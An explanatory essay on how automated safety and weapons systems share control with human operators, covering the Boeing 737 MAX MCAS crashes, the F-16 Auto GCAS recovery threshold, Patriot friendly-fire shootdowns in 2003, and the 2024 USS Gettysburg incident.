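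Delay used up time and also made the remaining task harder. A crew that could have turned the trim wheel at a lower speed might not have been able to a minute later, once the aircraft was flying faster, so they had to use that method well before impact for it to work.

About 32 s before impact, the recorder registered two very short nose-up inputs from the trim switches, which suggests the crew had turned electric trim back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later and the nose dropped.

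### One sensor and many warnings

On both aircraft, a single faulty angle-of-attack reading produced several confusing signals instead of a clear warning. The computers also used the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude readings, so the captain's instruments disagreed with the first officer's. The faulty reading also set off the stick shaker, a stall warning, although neither aircraft was stalling. Ethiopian 302 also had a master caution, a general alert that prompts the crew to look for a fault.

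These warnings pointed to different problems. A stick shaker normally means the aircraft is close to a stall, while an airspeed disagreement calls for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. Neither indicates that the stabiliser is moving by itself. On Lion Air 610, the first officer began the airspeed checklist 3 minutes 40 seconds after the captain first asked for its memory steps, and was still working through it as MCAS activated repeatedly. Controllers also gave the crew seven heading changes in about five minutes.

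Boeing expected crews to recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, the fault their procedure covered, but MCAS stopped whenever they trimmed and resumed after a pause. Even the captain who had saved the aircraft the night before reported that the speed trim system, an older function, was "running to the wrong direction".

Research cited by the NTSB suggests that competing alerts can overload people and narrow their attention, so they respond late or in the wrong order. The board compares the two accidents with Air France 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. Its crew got a series of failure messages but could not connect them to the right procedure.

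The 737 crews had to work out which of several faults mattered before they could choose which control to use, whereas a driver asked to resume control usually gets a single signal. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors might have helped, but it did not work on most MAX aircraft.

### Whether the crews could have recovered

Boeing argued that a trained crew was part of the safety design. After the Lion Air crash, one of its officials told American Airlines pilots that MCAS did not have a single point of failure, because the pilot was part of the system. The FAA's top safety official similarly told the House committee that the cockpit's design relied on pilots to intervene.

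There is good evidence that recovery was possible. The earlier Lion Air crew landed safely, and the captain of Lion Air 610 kept control for more than five minutes. By March 2019, pilots also had an FAA emergency directive that described repeated nose-down trim and instructed them to leave the trim switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Under the directive, they could first use electric trim to relieve the control forces. If the Ethiopian crew had fully relieved those forces with electric trim before cutting it out, and had reduced thrust, they would have had much less to correct by hand.

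When Ethiopia issued its final report in December 2022, the American NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but argued publicly that the crew could have recovered using the procedures they had. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, also publicly faulted the crew's actions and coordination.

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, had already criticised the FAA's directive in evidence to Congress. The directive did not name MCAS or explain how it used the sensors, and it required no training. Endsley also argued that the directive's long list of possible symptoms did not help pilots tell an MCAS fault from other problems. The FAA had removed the name MCAS from a draft because it worried that an unfamiliar term would confuse pilots in an emergency.

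The investigators are probably right that both aircraft were recoverable for a time. But a safety assessment needs to establish how many ordinary crews would recover, and one crew's recovery is weak evidence for that. In 2019, the NTSB cited the principle that designers should limit the consequences of human error.

In a December 2018 risk analysis, the FAA assumed that 1 pilot in 100 would not respond properly to an unwanted MCAS activation. Even with this low assumed failure rate and the emergency directive in force, it predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, or about one every two years, if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

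If only 1 crew in 100 failed to handle the fault, the chance that at least two of three crews would crash is about 3 in 10,000. The three known flights are not a fair sample, because other crews may have handled the fault without anyone connecting it to MCAS, but they still make a 1% failure rate hard to believe.

### What regulators changed

Regulators first reduced the aircraft's dependence on a fast pilot response. FAA (2021) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands among the safety issues in its review of the MAX. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training for its pilots.

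Changing the assumption itself is harder, because it affects other aircraft too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers supply validated recognition and reaction times for each fault, accounting for every other warning in the cockpit. Test pilots would then wait that long before recovering. That same year, the NTSB asked the FAA to have manufacturers recheck existing safety assessments that assumed an immediate and correct response. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing such assumptions.

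Congress addressed part of this problem in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which directed the FAA to write rules requiring that safety assessments of significant changes to existing airliner designs use "realistic pilot response times". Two years later, Congress also required the MAX fleet to have an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The deadline was tied to approval of the largest model, the MAX 10.

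In August 2024, the FAA updated its system-safety rule for airliners. An advisory group had recommended the change in 2001, and the joint review had asked the FAA to speed it up. The new rule deals mainly with hidden failures and combinations of failures. It sets no response time for pilots, because the one-second and three-second figures are in the separate guidance for test flights.

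## The fighter jet that waits until the pilot is out of time

Pilots had to step in when MCAS went wrong on the 737 MAX, whereas the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters steps in for the pilot. It takes the controls only when a dive has gone on so long that an alert pilot would already have pulled up, and returns them a few seconds later.

In 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, the pilot flew an undamaged aircraft into the ground, according to Lockheed Martin's page *Auto GCAS*. The company builds the F-16 and helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Some pilots black out in hard turns, which drain blood from the brain. Others lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long.

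Warnings have a mixed record, and they can't help a pilot who is unconscious. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) cites a finding that the rate of these crashes in American fighters had not changed significantly in 40 years, despite better training and cockpit warnings. However, the Navy's safety centre credited a terrain warning with significantly reducing them in its F/A-18s.

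### Predicting the recovery

Twelve times a second, the system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began its emergency recovery at that moment. The planned recovery is always to roll upright and pull up, normally at 5 g, with the wings producing lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight. At low speeds the wings cannot produce that much lift, so the system plans a gentler pull, down to 2 g.

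It then checks that path against a stored map:

1. GPS and inertial sensors supply the aircraft's position and velocity.
2. The software scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead.
3. It sorts the map points by distance and keeps the highest in each band, which turns the terrain into a simple side view.
4. It compares the predicted recovery with this side view plus a safety buffer.
5. If the two are about to meet, the autopilot flies the recovery.

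Because Auto GCAS extends the recovery path instead of the current one, it finds the latest useful action time directly.

If the aircraft is banked at 90° or less, the autopilot starts rolling and pulling up at the same time. Beyond 90°, the aircraft is partly upside down and pulling would steepen the dive, so the autopilot first rolls it back to less than 90°.

Most of the map comes from a radar survey by the Space Shuttle in February 2000 and gives the ground's height about every 90 m. The F-16 could have scanned the ground with its own radar, but that would help an enemy find it.

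### Why avoiding collisions comes third

The designers' first aim was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the mission, and their third was to avoid ground collisions. Suplisson explains that the third depends on the other two. A system that might steer a healthy aircraft into a hill is dangerous to install, and pilots will switch off one that keeps interrupting them. Many Navy pilots routinely disabled an early ground warning system before take-off because it gave too many false alarms.

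Both of the higher priorities reduce protection somewhat. If the navigation data become unreliable, Auto GCAS goes into standby. In early tests, the terrain scan also picked up canyon walls beside the aircraft and treated them as if they were ahead, which kept pilots from flying as low as they wanted. The engineers narrowed the scan for deliberate low flying, which reduced both the unwanted recoveries and the protection.

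LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study for the FAA on adapting the system to small civil aircraft, draw a similar lesson from the 737 MAX. Showing that a safety system prevents collisions is not enough, because it may also cause some. They compare the two using a risk ratio:

risk ratio = risk of collision with the system / risk of collision without it

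The numerator includes collisions the system was never designed to prevent, recoveries that fail, and collisions the system itself causes. A ratio below 1 means the system makes flying safer overall. They also propose a separate limit on false activations that create a danger of collision: one per 100,000 flight hours en route and one per 10,000 near airports. A system could therefore save more people than it killed and still fail their test by exceeding this limit.

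### The 1.5-second threshold

To avoid interfering, the designers needed to know when an alert pilot would already have acted. They measured this in 1997 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Test pilots flew a research F-16 towards the ground and triggered an automatic recovery when they felt comfortable doing so. The recovery always used the same roll and pull, so differences in flying technique did not affect the results. After each recovery the pilots rated their anxiety, and if it had felt comfortable, they tried the next one at a lower height.

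The team scored each recovery by its "time available", the seconds left before the planned manoeuvre could no longer clear the ground. The boundary between nuisance and acceptable recoveries was 1.5 s. The Air Force therefore designed Auto GCAS to act only when less than 1.5 s remains.

The 1.5 s is suitable for setting the Auto GCAS threshold, but it does not show how quickly a surprised pilot reacts, because these pilots were watching the ground and chose when to pull up. Boeing's assumption about the 737 MAX was dangerous if ordinary pilots were slower than test pilots. With Auto GCAS, a more cautious pilot would pull up earlier and never trigger the system. The threshold is more likely to be wrong for a bolder pilot, who might want to fly closer to the ground than the test pilots did.

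The threshold also depends on who is flying. LeClair and colleagues report that Air Force testers treat a planned dive as routine if it leaves more than 8 s to react, and as high-risk if it leaves less than 2.5 s. Below 1.5 s, the testers require a trusted automatic recovery system. The researchers consider it acceptable for the system to act with 4 to 10 s left when a civilian pilot is disoriented. They acknowledge that nobody has statistically validated the risk levels behind the Air Force's bands.

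An automatic recovery can start later than a warning because it does not have to leave time for the pilot to react. A warning is more likely to be a nuisance because it comes when an alert pilot may be about to pull up anyway. The F-16 has separate systems for warning and recovery. Sweden's Gripen fighter combines them and warns the pilot about 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before it takes over.

### A dive at 450 knots

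The trigger height can be estimated from the speed v, the dive angle γ and the pull-up load n, measured in g. While pulling up, the aircraft follows roughly a circle of radius v²/g(n − 1). Before that, it keeps descending at v sin γ for the time t that it takes to roll upright and build up the pull:

trigger height ≈ v²(1 − cos γ) / g(n − 1) + t × v sin γ + buffer

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30° and 450 knots (232 m/s) over flat ground, t is 1 s and the buffer is 30 m. The pull-up takes 183 m and the delay another 116 m, so the recovery must begin at 329 m. The other rows change one input at a time:

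| Speed | Dive angle | Pull-up | Trigger height | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 knots | 30° | 5 g | 329 m | 2.8 s |
| 450 knots | 60° | 5 g | 913 m | 4.6 s |
| 600 knots | 30° | 5 g | 510 m | 3.3 s |
| 450 knots | 30° | 2 g | 878 m | 7.6 s |

In the first row, the aircraft reaches the 1.5 s threshold at 472 m, 4.1 s before impact. The system waits another 1.2 s before acting. By then only the buffer is left, and the aircraft would use it up in about a quarter of a second.

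The last row shows why a weak recovery causes nuisance activations. An autopilot limited to 2 g has to act almost 5 s earlier than one that can pull 5 g, when a pilot who can pull harder has plenty of time left. Certified autopilots in civil aircraft generally pull less than 2 g. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that researchers agree a nuisance-free recovery should be "timely and aggressive".

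A delay can lose more altitude than the formula suggests if the dive is getting steeper. In 1995 an undetected fault made a research F-16's automated bombing system begin a 5-g barrel roll towards the ground from 500 feet. Auto GCAS took over at 420 feet and levelled the aircraft out at 290 feet. The pilot reacted half a second after the system did. Suplisson quotes an analysis showing that recovering half a second later would have taken another 475 feet, putting the aircraft 185 feet below ground level. In a steady dive at the same speed and angle, the aircraft would have lost less than 90 feet in half a second.

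### Saves and losses

Before the Air Force fielded Auto GCAS, a test programme made 103 flights, with 1,670 automatic recoveries. Some of the flights covered nine categories of past F-16 ground collisions, and the team concluded that the system would have prevented 98% of those accidents. By December 2014, the Air Force had it on all its operational Block 40 and 50 F-16s, the later models with digital flight controls.

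Counts of saves since then vary with their date. After a save in July 2020, AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Another AFRL page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The last two counts are undated, so the current total may be higher.

Deciding whether the software saved a jet is partly a matter of judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents, in 2016, 2020 and 2021. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only the one in 2020.

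In a clearer case, a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre on 5 May 2016, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The aircraft dived, and Auto GCAS began its recovery at about 8,700 feet and 650 knots, according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016). In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, the pilot recalls waking to the instructor shouting "recover, recover" and thinking at first that he was in bed.

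The pilot took perhaps 30 s to bring the aircraft under control. Even if all 8,700 feet had been clear air, a 30° dive at that speed would have reached the ground in 16 s. A fast, steep dive takes a lot of height to pull out of, so the height does not mean that the system acted early. At 650 knots and 60°, the formula gives a trigger height of about 5,700 feet above the ground.

The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* puts the F-16's rate of fatal ground collisions since installation at zero, a figure that cannot include aircraft without the system. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that Taiwan lost an F-16V and its pilot at sea on 6 January 2026, while still waiting for Auto GCAS. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, and engineers had to convert them partly to digital before installing the system.

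A month earlier, another Taiwanese pilot had blacked out and fallen from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before a wingman's repeated calls woke him. It is less clear whether Auto GCAS would have prevented the January crash. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews that the system depends on the aircraft's mission computer, so it could not have worked if that computer had failed.

Other gaps are deliberate, such as standby and the narrower scan in canyons. LeClair and colleagues give the example of a system that switches off when the landing gear is down, since a landing aircraft has to approach the ground.

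Nuisance activations are harder to count than saves. The test programme called its results nuisance-free, though LeClair and colleagues say that military users still expect some. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, who studied test pilots' trust in the system, call the tolerable number a "nuisance budget". For small civil aircraft, the FAA study proposes no more than one per 1,000 flight hours when cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains. Even with no nuisance activations, its 61 hours of test flights could have ruled out only rates above about one per 20 hours, so the study also recommends large numbers of simulations.

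### Returning control

According to Air Force Reserve Command, the autopilot keeps pulling up until the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain. Control then returns to the pilot, who does not have to confirm being ready. That would be dangerous in a car approaching a stopped lorry, where a driver who gets a takeover request still has to solve the emergency, but the F-16 is already climbing away from the ground. If the pilot is still unconscious, the system keeps checking the terrain and can presumably act again.

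It was harder to decide whether pilots should be able to override the system. They insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so the test team at first let them override it at any time. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, extensive testing and talks with F-22 test pilots changed that attitude. The version in service nevertheless has an override, and a pilot can also help with the recovery. In one save Lockheed Martin describes, the pilot woke during the recovery and pulled harder than the autopilot.

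The strongest reason to limit the pilot's override is that a disoriented pilot may fight a correct recovery. But a false activation close to the ground could kill a pilot who had no way to stop it. For small civil aircraft, LeClair and colleagues require a manual disconnect that gives the pilot immediate control, and want the terrain warning to stay on afterwards. They leave open whether, once the recovery ends, the autopilot should stay on until the pilot disconnects it, switch off, or return to what it was doing before.

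### Newer versions

The Air Force began fielding Auto GCAS on the F-35 in 2019, and the system should eventually protect more than 3,200 of these aircraft. The F-22 received a simpler version. As Suplisson describes it, the pilot sets a minimum altitude, and the aircraft pulls up if it is about to drop below that altitude, whatever the terrain.

The US Navy long relied on warnings. It planned an automatic version, but the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet had not flown into the ground since 2004, and by 2015 the Navy had decided the cost was not justified. Then, in September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would begin installing the automatic system on Super Hornets and on Growlers, their electronic-warfare variant. On 2 December 2026, Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Lockheed Martin would supply a system of this kind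 for Israel's F-16s, for tens of millions of dollars. Taiwan's defence minister expected installation to start at the end of 2026 and finish by the end of 2027.

Systems for avoiding other aircraft have proved harder to put into service. In 2017, AFRL flight-tested Auto ICAS, which combines protection against ground and mid-air collisions. Each aircraft has to know where the others are and how they are moving, but AFRL had no fast, encrypted data link suitable for operations. It planned tests for the F-35 with Britain in 2022 and expected the same problem. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes the air-to-air technology as developed, but the US has not announced that it is in service.

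### Why cars are harder

Waiting until the last moment works well when the hazard is a mountain, because a mountain does not move and the map shows it long before the aircraft arrives. Waiting does little harm as long as the recovery still works when it starts. That condition was not met in Tempe, where the car could no longer stop in time by the end of Uber's one-second pause.

A map of the road cannot show a lorry that broke down a minute ago, so a car has to detect the lorry with its own sensors and spend part of the remaining time confirming that it is real.

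The F-16 can also nearly always escape safely by climbing, since there is seldom anything above it. An automated car that brakes hard can be hit from behind, and one that swerves may hit another vehicle. Auto ICAS needs a data link to coordinate a few military aircraft, and an automated car has no such link with most of the cars around it.

Aircraft that cannot climb steeply have a similar problem. A heavy transport might have to start climbing miles before a mountain it could easily fly around. NASA gave a small drone three escape routes: straight up, left or right. With all three available, the drone never took evasive action unnecessarily. When the team disabled the turns, it repeatedly pulled up when it did not need to. Of 52 valid recoveries, 50 were turns.

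A car that could only brake would have the same problem. In the 110 km/h example, braking at 7 m/s² must begin 2.2 s before impact, but a driver can still swerve with 0.9 s left. Braking at 2.2 s may therefore interrupt a driver who was about to change lanes safely, but a car that waits until 0.9 s and then only brakes hits the obstacle at about 84 km/h. To wait that long and still avoid the obstacle, the car would have to swerve by itself and, as the UN rule requires, sense what is beside and behind it.

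A threshold based on expert behaviour would also be harder to set for cars. The F-16 programme tested a small group of highly trained pilots in one type of aircraft. Drivers differ far more in skill and caution, and they brake at different moments on a wet road or in heavy traffic. A car that waited as long as the boldest drivers do would rarely annoy anyone, but on a wet road it could brake too late to stop in time.

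## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

An air-defence battery must use radar to classify an approaching object as an enemy missile or a returning friendly aircraft, whereas Auto GCAS has a map of the hazards ahead. If the battery mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, the crew may believe they have seconds to prevent an impact, even though the aircraft poses no threat.

US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The batteries responded to a false hazard, the opposite of the error in Tempe, where the software took too long to recognise a real one. Waiting is safe when a hazard is false, but the crew do not know that it is.

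### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station, a van in which two people run the engagement. The Army first fielded the system in 1984 for use against aircraft, and later adapted it to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles as well. An engagement has four steps:

1. The radar detects an object and follows it. The record of its movement is called a track.
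2. The software classifies the track, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile.
3. For a ballistic missile, the software predicts where and when it will land, which shows whether it threatens the area the battery is defending.
4. The battery launches an interceptor, either with an operator's approval or automatically. An operator can still abort the interceptor in flight.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot software identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. A friendly aircraft should answer this coded radio signal automatically.

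The impact prediction is simplest for a ballistic missile, because after its motor burns out, its path depends mainly on gravity and air resistance. Ignoring air resistance, a missile at height h that is falling at speed u will land after

time to impact = (√(u² + 2gh) − u) / g

Multiplying the time left before impact by the missile's horizontal speed gives the distance to the impact point. If the missile is 30 km up and its downward and horizontal speeds are both 1,000 m/s, it will land in about 27 s, 27 km further on. If the interceptor has to launch at least 15 s before impact, the software and the crew have 12 s to decide.

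An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's signal, so its likely impact point is the battery itself.

Both predictions depend on how the software classifies the object. An aircraft can level out or turn, so if the software has mistaken it for a missile, the predicted impact time is meaningless, even if the radar has measured its position and speed accurately.

### Approval and veto

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains the system's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

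The two modes sit next to each other on the ten-level scale of automation that Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, take from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. For an alert operator with plenty of time, they differ little. But if the operator's time margin is negative, the mode determines what happens:

| Operator runs out of time | Semi-automatic (approval) | Automatic (veto) |
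|---|---|---|
| The missile is real | Nothing stops it | The battery engages it |
| The "missile" is a friendly aircraft | The aircraft flies on | The battery fires at it |

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where traffic is much heavier and tracks are harder to tell apart. In its first guidance, the Army therefore told units not to use the automatic mode.

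In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, because intercepting a ballistic missile was too fast and complicated for operators to control each step. According to Hawley, the apparent success made the Army complacent about the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports that Patriot had come close to firing on friendly aircraft.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator.

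The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no answer, and the crew fired in self-defence. The British board of inquiry found that they had followed their rules of engagement.

The board identified several failures that together made the Tornado look like a missile:

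- **Classification.** The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so they were very broad. The Tornado met them as it started to descend. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.
- **The aircraft's IFF.** Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before the flight and found it working, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure, which the cockpit might not have shown. The crew could not follow the procedure for a failed IFF without knowing that it had failed.
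- **The battery's IFF.** All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The board considered this a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered that code either.
- **Communications.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they had a poor picture of what else was in the air.
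- **Routing.** The Tornado was following the published return procedure. The board thought it might have taken a different route if the planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew would not have had to spot the mistake themselves. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms.

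Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives a very different figure for the decision, less than 10 s. ARI's *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* repeats the figure, but as the time from detection to the missile's impact, and concludes that the operator was effectively a witness. The British figure is more credible, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements, while Hawley mentions the ten seconds only in passing, in a discussion of ballistic missiles. The two figures may measure different intervals. The crew might have had a minute in which they could wait, but fired within ten seconds of the final classification.

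According to the British account, the crew decided to launch. They believed what the screen showed them, so a rule requiring human approval probably would not have saved the Tornado by itself.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. But the batteries stayed in automatic mode, so they would engage a track as soon as a launcher was ready.

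On 2 April (the date given in Bertuccelli's 2004 *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*), electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered the launchers brought to ready, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes the officer wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

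The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker to find the target as it gets close. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Hawley's 2007 report describes the software as misclassifying the aircraft itself, but the later account is more detailed.

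Standby was meant to add a human approval step. In practice, an order that sounded like preparation served as the approval. Once the officer had given it, nobody had a chance to veto the launch, only to abort the interceptor in flight. An Army board found that there had been enough evidence to abort and recommended reprimanding the officer. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

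The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get that permission. The Patriot units did not fire again during the campaign, and luckily Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that they needed to stop.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot also did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

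Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights over the same 30 days, so the two shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 flights. The error rate was low per flight, but real missiles were so rare that friendly aircraft were the victims in 2 of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18%.

Nine of the ten supposed ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged were real. The only supposed anti-radiation missile it engaged was the Tornado. A single case cannot establish a rate, but it supports the British board's view that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad for Iraq.

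The Defense Science Board found three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, leaving a Patriot battery "very much alone" on the battlefield. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft.

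On 25 March, between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot mistakenly fired a missile at a Patriot radar that had illuminated the aircraft. Nobody was hurt.

### Whether a veto counts as supervision

Hawley argues that people who supervise an automatic system and can stop it have a much harder job than designers assume. In a message about the shootdowns, the general in charge of Army air defence described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, the operator has to work out which aircraft are where, and then judge whether the software is right. That judgement requires a deep understanding of how the software can fail, which the Army's repetitive drills did not teach.

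An operator with only seconds has no time for most of this. American policy has long required "positive human control" of such systems, but Hawley says nobody has clearly defined the term, and that in practice it may mean little more than having someone at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

If the crew really had a minute, the Tornado shootdown supports Hawley's point about training better than his point about time. His argument also applies when an operator must approve a launch, because an operator who has only the software's classification has little basis for refusing. *Machine Failing* (2024) places more of the responsibility at an earlier stage, tracing the 2003 shootdowns partly to the way the military buys and develops software.

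The case for automatic firing is that people can die if operators wait when the missile is real. In an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, operators who had to approve every launch could fall behind, and Hawley accepts that such attacks call for a high level of automation. He also warns that operators can trust a system too little and hold it back. A missed missile can kill far more people than a mistaken launch. In February 1991, a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a software fault, not operator hesitation, stopped a Patriot battery from tracking it.

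### What waiting is worth

Whether to wait depends on how many tracks are false. Suppose that firing at a friendly aircraft kills its crew of two, and that a real missile kills ten people if it gets through. If the battery fires at once, it always hits its target. If the crew wait to check, they recognise 80% of false tracks, but 10% of real missiles get through because the interceptor launches too late. The table gives the expected deaths per track:

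| Share of tracks that are false | Fire at once | Wait and check | Never fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **0.10** | 0.97 | 9.5 |
| 18% | **0.36** | 0.89 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1.00 | **0.70** | 5.0 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 0.41 | **0.10** |

With these numbers, firing at once is best until 38% of tracks are false. Above 96%, it is best not to fire at all. In general, waiting is better than firing at once when

q × d × A > (1 − q) × m × B

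where q is the share of tracks that are false, d the share of false tracks that the check catches, A the deaths from a mistaken launch, m the share of real missiles that get through because of the wait, and B the deaths each of them causes.

At the 18% seen in 2003, firing at once is the better choice in the example. This does not by itself vindicate the Patriot crews, because the result depends heavily on m. If a crew has a minute, checking during the first part of it may let very few missiles through. If m is 1% instead of 10%, waiting is better whenever more than 6% of tracks are false. If the crew has 12 s, even a short check may let too many missiles through.

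The share q should also be calculated among tracks of the same kind, under the same conditions. It was probably much higher for anti-radiation missiles than for ballistic missiles in 2003. It also rises when a battery loses its communications or its IFF codes, because a missing reply is then weaker evidence of an enemy. Using a single mode for all targets ignores these differences. It would make more sense to fire automatically at a group of ballistic missiles and require approval for a lone track that might be an aircraft.

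### Changes after 2003

The Army later gave Patriot a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents the battery from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. Hawley describes it in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Weapon Safe replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby, which had contributed to the loss of the F/A-18.

The Army also increased oversight of engagement decisions. Crews now train on situations like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classification. As of 2017, the Air Force still had to authorise any Patriot launch.

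Hawley found less progress in how long crews train and how long they stay in the job. In a 2006 test of software meant to fix the problems seen in Iraq, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still too frequent, and he thought the test crews had been poorly trained. In 2011, he quoted the Pentagon's director of testing as saying that Patriot now required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, he reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

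The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations by May 2004. A crew who know that their IFF has failed can follow a different procedure long before a battery has to decide whether to fire.

### USS Gettysburg

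Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets preparing to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one aircraft after its crew of two had ejected. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet they shot down for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement, which had attacked the ships with missiles and drones that night.

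The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, found that the commanding officer had decided to fire, and that the decision was wrong given all the information available to him. It also found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, as quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

Many of the failures resembled those of 2003. The ship's IFF had broken down repeatedly, and the operators on duty did not know it was not working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also been unreliable. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead also had problems. Breaking Defense reports that the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

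According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), people on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed. In the example above, this means they thought q was close to zero, so firing at once looked right. Their systems showed the two Super Hornets as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

The cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. During that period, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The order would have had to come within about a minute of the first launch to prevent the second. Task & Purpose reports that the investigators found the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second launch. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

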